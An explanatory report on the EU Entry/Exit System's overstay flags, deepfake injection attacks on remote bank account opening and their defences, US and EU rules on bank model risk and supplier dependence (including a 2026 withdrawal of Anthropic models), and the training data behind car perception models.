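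The delay doesn't cover everything in those countries. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, summarising a Guardian article, reported that difficulties remained at 12 airports, out of some 1,500 crossing points in the scheme. Frankfurt and Amsterdam were among the airports already taking fingerprints. The 12 airports are less than 1% of the crossing points, but a large airport handles far more visitors than a small road crossing.

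The count of days can still be correct when biometrics are switched off, because an officer can record the passport number and the time. Without biometrics, though, the system can't confirm who is holding the passport or search for duplicates. The count will be wrong if the crossing never reaches the central database. Pasola notes that airports could use an older system during suspensions, and raises the possibility that the two systems don't exchange records. This is one possible cause of some of the missing exits.

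The regulation already has a procedure for technical failures. Officers store the crossing data locally and send them to the central system once it works again. If they cannot store the data locally, they write them down by hand and stamp the passport. If officers used the same procedure when queues get too long, the record of an exit would arrive late instead of never, and the traveller might have a stamp in the meantime.

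### The Commission's evidence that the system works

The Commission points to the number of travellers refused entry. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System* reports that by 10 April the system had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, almost 700 of them for people whom the authorities considered a security threat. By the summer, refusals had reached 43,728. According to The Connexion, the Commission told Politico that 16,383 of these travellers had not justified their visit and that 8,739 would have exceeded their time limit.

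Some of the detections would have been difficult with stamps alone. Biometric Update mentions people who tried to enter or leave on a different passport, and one victim of human trafficking. One-to-many searches are meant to catch people who switch passports.

The total number of refusals is weaker evidence, because border officers refused people before the system existed. eu-LISA's figures for January to March 2026 give the reasons for 19,985 refusals:

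| Reason for refusal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or conditions of the stay not justified | 7,202 | 36% |
| 90 days already used | 4,353 | 22% |
| Alert in the EU's shared police and border database | 2,705 | 14% |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 | 13% |
| False passport, visa or permit | 200 | 1% |
| Refusal to give biometric data | 17 | 0.1% |
| Other reasons | 2,851 | 14% |

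An officer could have refused many of these people by asking questions and reading their documents. The table doesn't show how many refusals began with a biometric match that nothing else would have revealed, so we can't use it to judge what the matching adds.

The second row is a problem for the Commission's argument. Many crossings went unrecorded during the gradual introduction. The authorities aimed to register about 10% of eligible travellers at first, at least 35% from 9 January and 50% from 10 March, according to IMI Daily's *EU's Entry/Exit System Catches 4,000 Overstayers in First Four Months*. If half of all crossings are recorded at random, half of the travellers with a recorded entry will have no recorded exit. EU law therefore required officers to disregard the calculator until the introduction was complete, and eu-LISA published no figures on overstayers for that period because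 the calculator's information wasn't reliable.

The officers who refused those 4,353 people should therefore have used other evidence, such as stamps. The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026) describes the "nearly 7,000" overstayers in the Commission's report on the state of Schengen, and the same applies to most of them. The report's figures run to 20 April, only ten days after the system became fully operational. Many of these people may well have overstayed, but the numbers aren't evidence that the automatic count works.

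The Commission's figures also don't include wrongful flags. The Fundamental Rights Agency cites an estimate of about 300 million crossings a year. If half of them are exits, and the system misses only 1 exit in 10,000, it will produce

150,000,000 / 10,000 = 15,000

false overstayers a year, unless somebody corrects their files first. That is more than the 8,739 people refused over the time limit by the summer. The real rate of missed exits is unknown, and complaints to a consumer organisation can't establish it. But the authorities could estimate it by comparing a sample of airline passenger lists with the recorded exits.

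### Treating a flag as a question

The Fundamental Rights Agency tells border guards not to presume automatically that a traveller has overstayed. It says they should explain what the system shows, let the traveller offer evidence against it, and say how to appeal against a refusal. The agency also warns them not to take the system's accuracy "for granted", because the rate of false results will never be zero. It based its advice on research carried out in 2024, before the system started, including a survey of 177 border guards at nine crossing points.

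Under the Entry/Exit System regulation, authorities may presume an overstay when a traveller inside the Schengen area has no recorded entry, but they are not required to. They must correct the file if the traveller disproves the presumption. The system automatically flags a missing exit, but people decide how to respond.

Correcting the file can take a long time. The Marechaussee ask for a copy of the passport and proof of the journey, such as boarding passes, and say a decision may take the full 45 days allowed by law. Even after a decision, they may be unable to correct or erase data immediately because some of the system's functions are not yet available. Moyes had to hire an immigration lawyer, and Portuguese officials wanted a passport copy certified by a lawyer and proof that she had left, according to the Frommer's article *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You*. Errors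 can also spread, because the EU is linking the system to its other databases on asylum, immigration and policing.

The woman who returns on 1 June can't wait 45 days at the airport. If she has her boarding pass from 10 March, the officer can compare the name and date with her passport and ask the airline whether she took the flight. If she threw the boarding pass away, a payslip or a doctor's appointment in Britain could show she was at home in April. The officer has to be willing to look at such evidence even though the screen shows 93 days.

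## Fake video and fake documents in remote account opening

Unlike a border officer, a bank that lets people open accounts by phone cannot hold the applicant's passport or see the applicant in person. Some applicants are criminals, and the bank receives its pictures and video from the applicant's own device.

### What the bank receives

Suppose Nora wants to open a bank account. She types her name and address into the bank's app, photographs her identity card, and films her face for a few seconds while turning her head. The bank or a contractor then runs three programs. The *document check* looks for signs of forgery on the card. The *liveness check* estimates whether the video shows a living person in front of the camera. A face matcher compares the video with the photo on the card, much as a passport gate would.

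| Input | How it could be false | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Stolen or invented | Comparison with official or commercial records |
| Picture of the card | A forged card, a photographed printout or an edited image file | Document check |
| Photo on the card | The impostor's face on Nora's card | Document check |
| Video of the face | A mask or screen in front of the camera, or a file that replaces the camera's video | Liveness check |
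| Information about the phone | Software that imitates a phone or camera | Attestation |

An impostor rarely has to beat all of these checks. If he pastes his own face onto Nora's card, he can submit a real video of himself, and only the document check can expose the fraud. If he has an unaltered picture of her card and a fake video of her, the document check and the face matcher will both correctly pass him, because the card is genuine and the faces match. The bank then depends on the liveness check alone.

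Part of the document check is arithmetic. Passports and many identity cards have machine-readable lines with *check digits*. For a birth date of 12 August 1974, written 740812, a program multiplies the digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results to get 122, and keeps the last digit, 2. If a forger changes the year to 94, the sum becomes 136, so the check digit should be 6 and the printed 2 no longer matches. This catches careless forgers, but the formula is public, so a careful forger can work out the correct digit and print it. Most of the document check therefore consists of judging how the document looks.

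### Why a good liveness check can miss an injected video

In a presentation attack, the camera films the fake, and filming leaves traces such as a screen's pixel grid or reflections on paper. The best current systems detect screens easily, according to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025). Kévin Carta runs CLR Labs, a French laboratory that sells tests of such systems, and edited the European specification for testing them.

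In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's video with a false one before the bank's software analyses it. The false video may be a stolen recording, an altered recording or an entirely synthetic face. Because it isn't filmed from a screen, it shows no traces of one and loses little or no quality.

A liveness model calculates a score L(x) from a video x. If an impostor injects a genuine recording that Nora once made for another company, x is the same as if it had come straight from her camera, so L(x) is the same too. More training can't fix this, because x contains no information about how it reached the bank. The model correctly classifies the video as showing a living person, but it can't detect that she isn't the one applying.

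Injection also makes it easier to try again. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that specialists at the European Association for Biometrics regard presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject video can repeat it in volume. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for services that check identity for US federal agencies, require that fewer than 7% of impostors get through with a fake shown to the camera. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

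1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

Someone using masks might need a day to make ten attempts, while software needs much less time. The 7% limit covers only presentation attacks, and NIST sets no maximum for injected video.

### What the authorities have counted

Many of the dramatic growth figures for injection attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, collects suspicious activity reports from banks and other financial firms. Its *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* (2024) found that about 1.6 million of the reports filed in 2021, or 42%, were related to identity. These reports described $212 billion in suspicious activity.

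These figures cover misuse of existing accounts as well as the opening of new ones. They reflect suspected fraud rather than proven losses, and they predate most of today's video generators. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that since 2023 it had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving altered or generated identity documents, but it gave no count. Identity fraud is certainly a large problem, but the share that involves injected video is unknown, partly because banks can't count the fakes they accepted without noticing.

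### Protecting the route from the camera

The bank can make old recordings less useful by giving random instructions, such as "look left, then up". A prepared video would fit half the time if there were only two possible sequences, but less than 1% of the time if the bank gave three instructions in a row, each chosen from five movements (5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences). The first working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. It also says that the bank's server must choose the sequence, since an attacker could tamper with a choice made on the phone.

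An attacker can respond by generating the fake video live, so that it follows any instruction. But live fakes usually have more visible flaws than those prepared in advance, so software that looks for such flaws is more likely to detect them. Asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face makes flaws even more likely. Like morph detectors, this detection software may perform badly on fakes made with unfamiliar tools.

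Other detectors look for signs that the video didn't come from a camera. The resolution may be wrong for that model of phone, or the app may find software imitating a camera. On a phone, the app can also compare the video with the motion sensor. If Nora's hand shakes, the picture should shift at the same moment, but an injected video probably won't match the phone's movements. A web page gives developers less control over the camera, so banks that accept applications from a laptop can run fewer of these checks.

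A phone can also attest that it started its maker's unaltered operating system and that the app is the bank's own version. This makes substitution harder, but it has the same limits as attestation on a rented server.

With *signed capture*, the camera would sign each video together with a fresh random number from the bank, so a video substituted later would fail the signature check. According to Biometric Update, the European specialists consider this technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection. The bank would still need a liveness check, because the camera would also sign a real video of a mask.

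| Defence | Fake shown to the camera | Fake injected after the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness model | Often catches it | Catches it only if the fake has flaws |
| Random instructions | Stop most old recordings | Stop most old recordings, but not live fakes |
| Attestation of phone and app | No effect | Makes it harder |
| Signed capture | No effect | Stops it while the camera's key is secret |

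NIST requires identity services to check by technical means whether a real camera produced the video, such as by looking for fake cameras and phones with disabled security. The services must also examine every submitted picture and video for manipulation. NIST only recommends attestation and authenticated cameras. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* advises combining several measures, which makes sense because they fail in different ways.

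### Training a document check without real documents

Developers need thousands of images of genuine and forged cards to train a document check. Banks have such images but can rarely share them, because they show names, faces and document numbers. Researchers therefore make synthetic images, or print mock cards with invented details and photograph them.

*FantasyID* (Korshunov and colleagues, 2025), from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, is a public dataset of this kind. The researchers designed cards for imaginary issuers, in various styles and languages, with the faces of real people. They printed the cards and photographed them with three devices to create the genuine examples. Then they used AI tools to alter the images, as a forger might before injecting them.

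They tested several leading forgery detectors on the result. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine cards in one part of the data. On a separate test set, the detectors missed close to half of the forgeries. NIST allows a document check to accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. The tests aren't identical, since NIST's limits apply to a complete document check and also cover physical forgeries, but missing half would be about five times the permitted rate.

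It isn't clear how well these detectors would work on real cards. They could do better, because real cards have known layouts and security features that a specialised program can look for. They could also do worse, because a model trained on mock cards may learn to spot the traces of one printer or editing program, which won't help it recognise next year's forgeries. The dataset's provenance is excellent, since its makers know exactly how they produced every image, but that doesn't show whether the dataset is valid for a particular bank's use.

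NIST's answer is to test the check under conditions close to those of real use, on every type of document the service accepts. A service that tests with its customers' documents needs their consent. A bank could run such a test on documents from consenting customers and known forgeries from the police, without publishing the images.

### Reading the chip instead of the page

If Nora's card or passport has a chip, her phone can read it by radio and pass the signed data to the bank. The bank checks the issuing country's signature itself, as a border computer does, so it hardly matters whether the phone can be trusted. NIST therefore exempts such cryptographic checks from its 10% limits, which apply only to judging images.

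The bank also gets the original digital photo, which is better for face matching than a picture of a small, shiny print. But a copied chip may pass if the document cannot prove that its chip is the original, and a morphed photo will pass either way.

The selfie video has no signature comparable to the chip's. A thief with Nora's real passport and a convincing fake video of her can present a valid chip and pass the face match. Reading the chip removes the weakest part of the document check, but it does not help establish whether the video shows a live person.

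### What a laboratory tests

Europe has had a common method for testing defences against injection since November 2024, when CEN, one of its official standards bodies, published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually called CEN/TS 18099. The specification has three levels: basic, substantial and high. Carta explains that the laboratory first tries to get a false video past the system, then tries to repeat the attack. If both attempts succeed, the laboratory rates how difficult the attack was.

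The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a worldwide standard based on the European one. Its 2025 draft roughly indicates the effort involved, though the final numbers may differ from those in the draft and in the European standard.

| Level in the ISO draft | Kinds of fake | Ways of injecting | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 |
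| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 |

Under the draft, the laboratory scores each successful attack by difficulty, and an attack above the level of the test doesn't count against the product. Attacks with 30 to 39 points are "substantial" and those with 40 or more are "high". For a product tested at the substantial level, an attack worth 35 points would count against it but one worth 45 would not. Laboratories must also test the product with honest users. The draft mentions 15% as an example of too many wrongful rejections, which is lenient compared with the 1% that NIST allows for face matching.

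A pass at the high level shows that specialists couldn't reliably get in with about six weeks of one person's work. That is much better evidence than a vendor's assurance, but criminals can take longer and can use generators that didn't exist at the time of the test. Carta himself tells audiences that no system is invulnerable. The European specification, published in Sweden by SIS as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), also excludes presentation attacks and cryptographic mechanisms, so a buyer needs separate evidence for the liveness check and for any signing hardware in the phone.

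The test is becoming compulsory for some companies. Trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and certificates in the EU, follow the standard ETSI TS 119 461 when they check identities. For the stricter of its levels, an accredited laboratory must test the injection defences at level high before the end of 2026, according to a passage quoted by FF News. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that the same deadline applies to tests of presentation attacks and face matching.

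The European specification is provisional, and its initial three-year term ends in late 2027. ISO/IEC still lists the international version, which would replace it, as a working draft. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports that Allgrove, a testing specialist, expected in February 2026 that the draft would need almost two more years. CEN may therefore have to extend the European specification.

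### The EU digital identity wallet

EU law gave every member state until 24 December 2026 to offer a *digital identity wallet*, a phone app that holds digital versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences. The wallet would let a bank stop judging pictures altogether. When Nora applies for an account, the app sends her name and date of birth with the issuer's signature. It also signs a random number from the bank, as a passport chip with active authentication does, to show that the data don't come from a copy.

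In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered a wallet and that the other 24 would probably miss the deadline. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two accounts differ slightly on whether any countries would be on time, perhaps because a country can release an app before anyone can certify it.

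Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline. Liang (2026) reports in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* that about 40 partners will accept it at first. Opening a bank account will be among the first uses, according to Hesse (2026) in *EUDI-Wallet wird d-you*. Because the wallet is voluntary, banks will need another method to check everyone who doesn't have one, and an impostor can choose that method.

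The wallet also has to be issued to the right person. Under a draft of the Commission's rules, reproduced on inza.blog, people can identify themselves with an electronic identity at the EU's highest level of assurance. People with one at the next level down, "substantial", can add a remote procedure that makes up the difference, which may bring back the selfie video. Carta calls injection a major threat at this stage. The rules therefore refer to the European injection test, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*.

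An impostor who enrols as Nora gets a wallet with genuine signatures, much as a morphed photo can end up in a genuine passport. Suppose ten banks accept the wallet, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against either a bank's own video check or enrolment. On average, 1,000 attempts on the banks' checks produce one fraudulent account, while 1,000 attempts on enrolment produce one wallet that can open an account at each of the ten banks. Enrolment would have to be ten times as hard to fool to keep the number of fraudulent accounts the same.

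A state has some advantages over a bank here. It can require a chip card and PIN, or a visit to an office. It can also withdraw a fraudulent wallet for all ten banks at once, but only if somebody notices the fraud. NIST requires American identity services to notify the person after a successful check, using an address or phone number the service has confirmed, and to explain how to dispute it. A letter to Nora's registered home would tell her that someone had opened a wallet in her name, unless the impostor had changed the address first.

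## Bank models under the US guidance of April 2026

Once Nora has her account, the bank uses other models to estimate whether she would repay a loan and to detect signs that a thief is using her card. Banks have relied on statistical models like these for decades, and they call the work of controlling them *model risk management*. In the United States, three federal agencies advise banks on it: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

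On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced guidance from 2011. Bankers call the old text SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2, after the numbers of the Federal Reserve letters that announced them. The newer letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

### How a bank checks its own models

The work usually starts with an *inventory*, a list of the models the bank uses or is developing. The entry for the loan model might give its purpose, owner, data sources and known weaknesses. If a credit bureau discovers errors in its records, the bank can look up which models use those records.

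*Validation* is a review of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. If the bank trained its loan model on loans from 2015 to 2019, when interest rates were low, the validators would ask whether those borrowers resemble today's and would test the model on loans from later years.

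They would also compare its predictions with what happened, which the agencies call *outcomes analysis*. Say the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so that about 200 should default. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move that number by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If 260 borrowers default, the excess is more than four times as large, and the validators should suspect the model. But a recession or a factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validators should also check whether other lenders had the same rise in defaults.

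The bank sees outcomes only for the people it lent to. If the model wrongly refuses Nora, she never gets the chance to repay, and the bank's records won't show the mistake. Fraud models have a similar problem, since the bank counts undetected fraud as legitimate payments.

*Monitoring* continues these checks while the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. The agencies also warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs is risky if people misuse it. For example, a bank might apply a model built for mortgages to credit cards.

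### What the agencies changed

The law firm Orrick, which advises financial companies, compares the old and new texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Complex methods only, and no longer those based on "mathematical" theories; simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
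| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisation chart |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The new guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models, but no bank has to follow it. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote reserves their power to act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. A bank could therefore skip the inventory without criticism, but examiners could intervene if a neglected model endangered it.

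The old text was also guidance, but many banks treated it as a set of rules. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, classified SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act uses "rule" broadly, for documents that agencies must send to Congress, so the classification didn't make the guidance binding on banks.

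SR 26-2 treats data mainly as a question of validity. The agencies recommend assessing the quality and relevance of a model's data, and they count poor inputs as a source of risk. They don't mention hashes, signatures or data poisoning. SR 11-7 came closer to covering integrity, because it told banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. Orrick lists the checks on computer code among the details the agencies removed. Other rules still require banks to secure their computers, but a validator who follows SR 26-2 could test a fraud detector thoroughly without asking which software libraries it uses.

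Models from outside suppliers are harder to examine because the supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. The agencies still want banks to validate these models, or have someone else do it, and to learn what they can about the design and development data. A bank can always compare the model's predictions with real outcomes.

SR 11-7 also advised banks to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable. The new section on suppliers omits this advice, though the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on outside suppliers covers the end of a contract.

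### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 still covers most machine learning, including a typical fraud detector. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making a payment. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management.

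The opinion article in American Banker accepts one argument for the exclusion, that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful use of them. It also reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new text. But it criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with an owner and a validator. When several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

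In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned. There was no sign of the request by early December.

Examiners have not waited for it, and by June they were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

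The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", after a recent executive order, but the framework covers the generative and agentic systems banks already use. OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system more by what could go wrong than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve closer attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's topics include suppliers, cybersecurity and recovery from failures, so it covers several matters that SR 26-2 leaves out. However, it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so banks can see what examiners may ask but not which answers would be adequate.

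Britain is stricter. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024, and they don't exclude AI. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and one of the five principles covers independent validation. The principles formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and those banks can't treat them as optional.

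### Checking whether the applicants have changed

A loan may take a year or more to go bad, so outcomes analysis can give a late warning. Banks therefore also watch the data coming in. A common check is the *population stability index*, which compares today's applicants with those the developers used to build the model. The bank sorts applicants into bands, for instance by income, and calculates

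index = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected shares come from the development data.

| Income band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 60% | 55% | −0.05 | −0.087 | 0.004 |
| High | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
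| Total | | | | | 0.059 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The index is 0 when nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 should be investigated. A bank using that rule would take no action at 0.06, even though the share of low-income applicants has risen by half. If the model is least accurate for them, that rise could matter a great deal.

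The thresholds are also the same regardless of the number of applicants. Even if the population stays the same, chance produces an average index of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of new applicants), assuming the development data are much larger. With three bands and 100 new applicants, that average is 0.02, so an index of 0.06 could be due to chance. With 100,000 new applicants, the average is 0.00002, and 0.06 would be a real change.

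The index can show that an advertising campaign has attracted a different kind of customer or that a data feed has broken, but it isn't very sensitive to broken feeds. If one income in ten arrived as zero by mistake, the shares would become 28%, 54% and 18%, and the index would be only 0.035. Counting missing and zero values separately would reveal the fault much sooner.

The index would stay at 0 if unemployment doubled the default rate in every band, even though the model's predictions would be badly wrong. It would also stay at 0 if an intruder swapped the incomes of rich and poor applicants, because each band would keep its size. A hash taken before the swap would detect that change. Neither check would detect the gang in the earlier payment reference example, because its payments were authentic and moving 250 payments out of a million from the middle band to the low one changes the index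 by only about 0.0000004.

If the model treated some group unfairly from the start, the bank may be repeating that mistake even while the index is steady, because the index measures only how closely new applicants resemble the old ones.

### What the court decided about Wells Fargo

The litigation against Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, is about this kind of unfairness. G+D states as fact that the bank's AI learned to discriminate from decades of biased lending. The plaintiffs alleged something close to that, but the main ruling on their evidence did not confirm it.

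The first lawsuit dates from February 2022. More followed after Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners' applications to refinance their mortgages in 2020, while other lenders had together approved 71%. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, the court merged six cases. The combined complaint of March 2023 accused the bank of "digital redlining" through algorithms that drew on historical data. (Redlining is the old practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods.)

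On 5 August 2025, Judge James Donato ruled on whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of at least 119,100 applicants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes how the bank's system worked, based mainly on statements from the bank that the plaintiffs didn't dispute. Two scoring models, each a scorecard that fitted on two or three sheets of paper, used credit-bureau records to estimate the risk of default. Neither used AI. A separate program applied thousands of business rules to sort applications into risk classes. Human underwriters then made the final decisions.

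The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used a statistical method called regression to compare approval rates while allowing for differences in the main lending criteria. White applicants still had a higher approval rate. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, didn't substantially disagree about the gap. She argued that averages couldn't show why the bank had refused particular people, and that somebody would have to read at least a sample of the files.

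The plaintiffs relied on *disparate impact*, a legal theory under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. They had to show that a specific policy had caused the gap. Donato found that they had presented no evidence of such a cause for the group as a whole, and he refused to let them sue as a class. He did not rule that Wells Fargo had treated every applicant fairly. The plaintiffs' individual claims remained, and he still had to decide on the bank's request to dismiss them without a trial.

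In May 2026, another judge approved a $110 million settlement of a separate suit, in which shareholders accused the bank of mismanagement through discriminatory hiring and lending. The settlement is not a finding that the accusations were true. Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo's $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026) reported that $100 million of it goes to mortgage assistance for people on low and moderate incomes.

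According to the plaintiffs, the bank itself had identified three inputs that might stand in for race, including the average age of an applicant's credit accounts. The ruling did not depend on forged applications or altered credit reports. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have accounts old enough to earn extra points. A scorecard that awards those points will favour white applicants on average, even if it never receives anyone's race, every record is authentic and the computer adds the points correctly.

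Under disparate-impact law, a lender can defend a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group by showing a legitimate reason for it, for example that older accounts predict repayment. The plaintiffs can still win if they identify an equally effective policy that does less harm to that group. To settle whether one exists, the two sides would need to build and test alternative scorecards. They could use provenance records to help obtain the right data, but not to determine which scorecard was fair.

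SR 26-2 may not help much with a system like this one. A bank could argue that a scorecard simple enough to work out by hand isn't "complex", and that a program of fixed rules isn't a model at all. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring the day the new guidance appeared. The laws against discrimination in lending still apply, and in the EU the AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use.

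### What DORA requires of banks that use outside suppliers

A bank with well-validated models can still lose access to them. If it runs its loan model on rented servers and sends customers' questions to another company's language model, either supplier can fail or cut the bank off. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this dependence for banks, insurers and most other financial firms.

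DORA requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with IT suppliers and, for important services, to record the subcontractors the service depends on. A bank that buys a chatbot from a small software company might find that the answers come from a large AI developer's model running on a third company's servers. When supervisors combine the registers of many banks, they can see how many would be in trouble if that developer stopped supplying its model.

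The firm also needs an exit plan for every supplier that supports a critical or important function. It has to identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and operations, and test the plan sufficiently. The contract must require the old supplier to keep the service going during a transition period.

European supervisors also oversee suppliers whose failure would endanger the financial system. They can demand documents, inspect premises, recommend changes and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. A supplier can reject the recommendations, but national authorities may then make banks suspend or end their use of the service. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. When a bank uses an AI model through one of those clouds, these supervisors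 may therefore oversee the cloud provider but not the model's developer.

DORA also requires critical non-EU suppliers to set up a subsidiary in the EU. This gives European supervisors a local company to deal with, but the parent company is still subject to the laws of its own country.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everybody. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Two days later, the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*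 (2026).

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable for almost three weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the work done in that time as making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

During those weeks JPMorgan also removed Anthropic's Claude from its Hong Kong staff's tools, but *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives licensing terms as the reason. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs had made a similar move in April, two months before the export controls. An international bank may therefore have to check separately for each office whether its staff can use a model.

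Suppose a European bank had been using Fable 5 to summarise 4,000 fraud alerts a day, and that each summary saved an investigator ten minutes. Without the model, the bank would have needed

4,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 667

extra hours of work every day, or about 83 more full-time investigators, starting that weekend. Attestation can't keep a service running, and DORA's transition period wouldn't have helped either, since a contract between a bank and its supplier can't override an order from the supplier's government.

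The bank could keep a second model ready, but if that one also came from an American developer, the same government could withdraw both. If the bank instead downloaded a model's weights and ran it on its own machines, nobody could switch it off remotely. That model may be less capable, though, and the bank would have to pay for machines that sit idle most of the time.

The bank would need to validate in advance whichever replacement model it chose. The replacement might miss details in the alerts that Fable 5 had picked up, or perform badly with instructions written for Fable 5. The bank could check for these problems by giving both models the same few hundred old alerts every month and having an investigator compare the summaries.

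## Driving software in cars, from training data to update

Bank staff can work by hand for a while if they lose access to a model, but a car that steers itself gives people much less time to step in, since it travels 28 metres every second at 100 kilometres an hour. Its *perception model* finds lanes, traffic signs and people in the camera images, and other programs use the results to decide when to steer and brake. The carmaker has to get the model right before selling the car and before sending out each update.

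### From road recordings to a trained model

Developers start with recordings from test cars. Labellers outline every person and lane marking in selected pictures, a training program adjusts the model until it reproduces those outlines, and developers test it on pictures they held back from training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. After the sale, customers' cars flag scenes that the model seems to have misread. Labellers correct them, and the developers retrain the model and send it out again.

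Software now drafts many of the labels, and people check them. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm report that one outlining tool has cut manual work by about a third. But its mistakes are hard to predict, which makes checking slow. If the tool regularly misses people in dark clothes and the checkers don't notice, the perception model will learn to miss them too.

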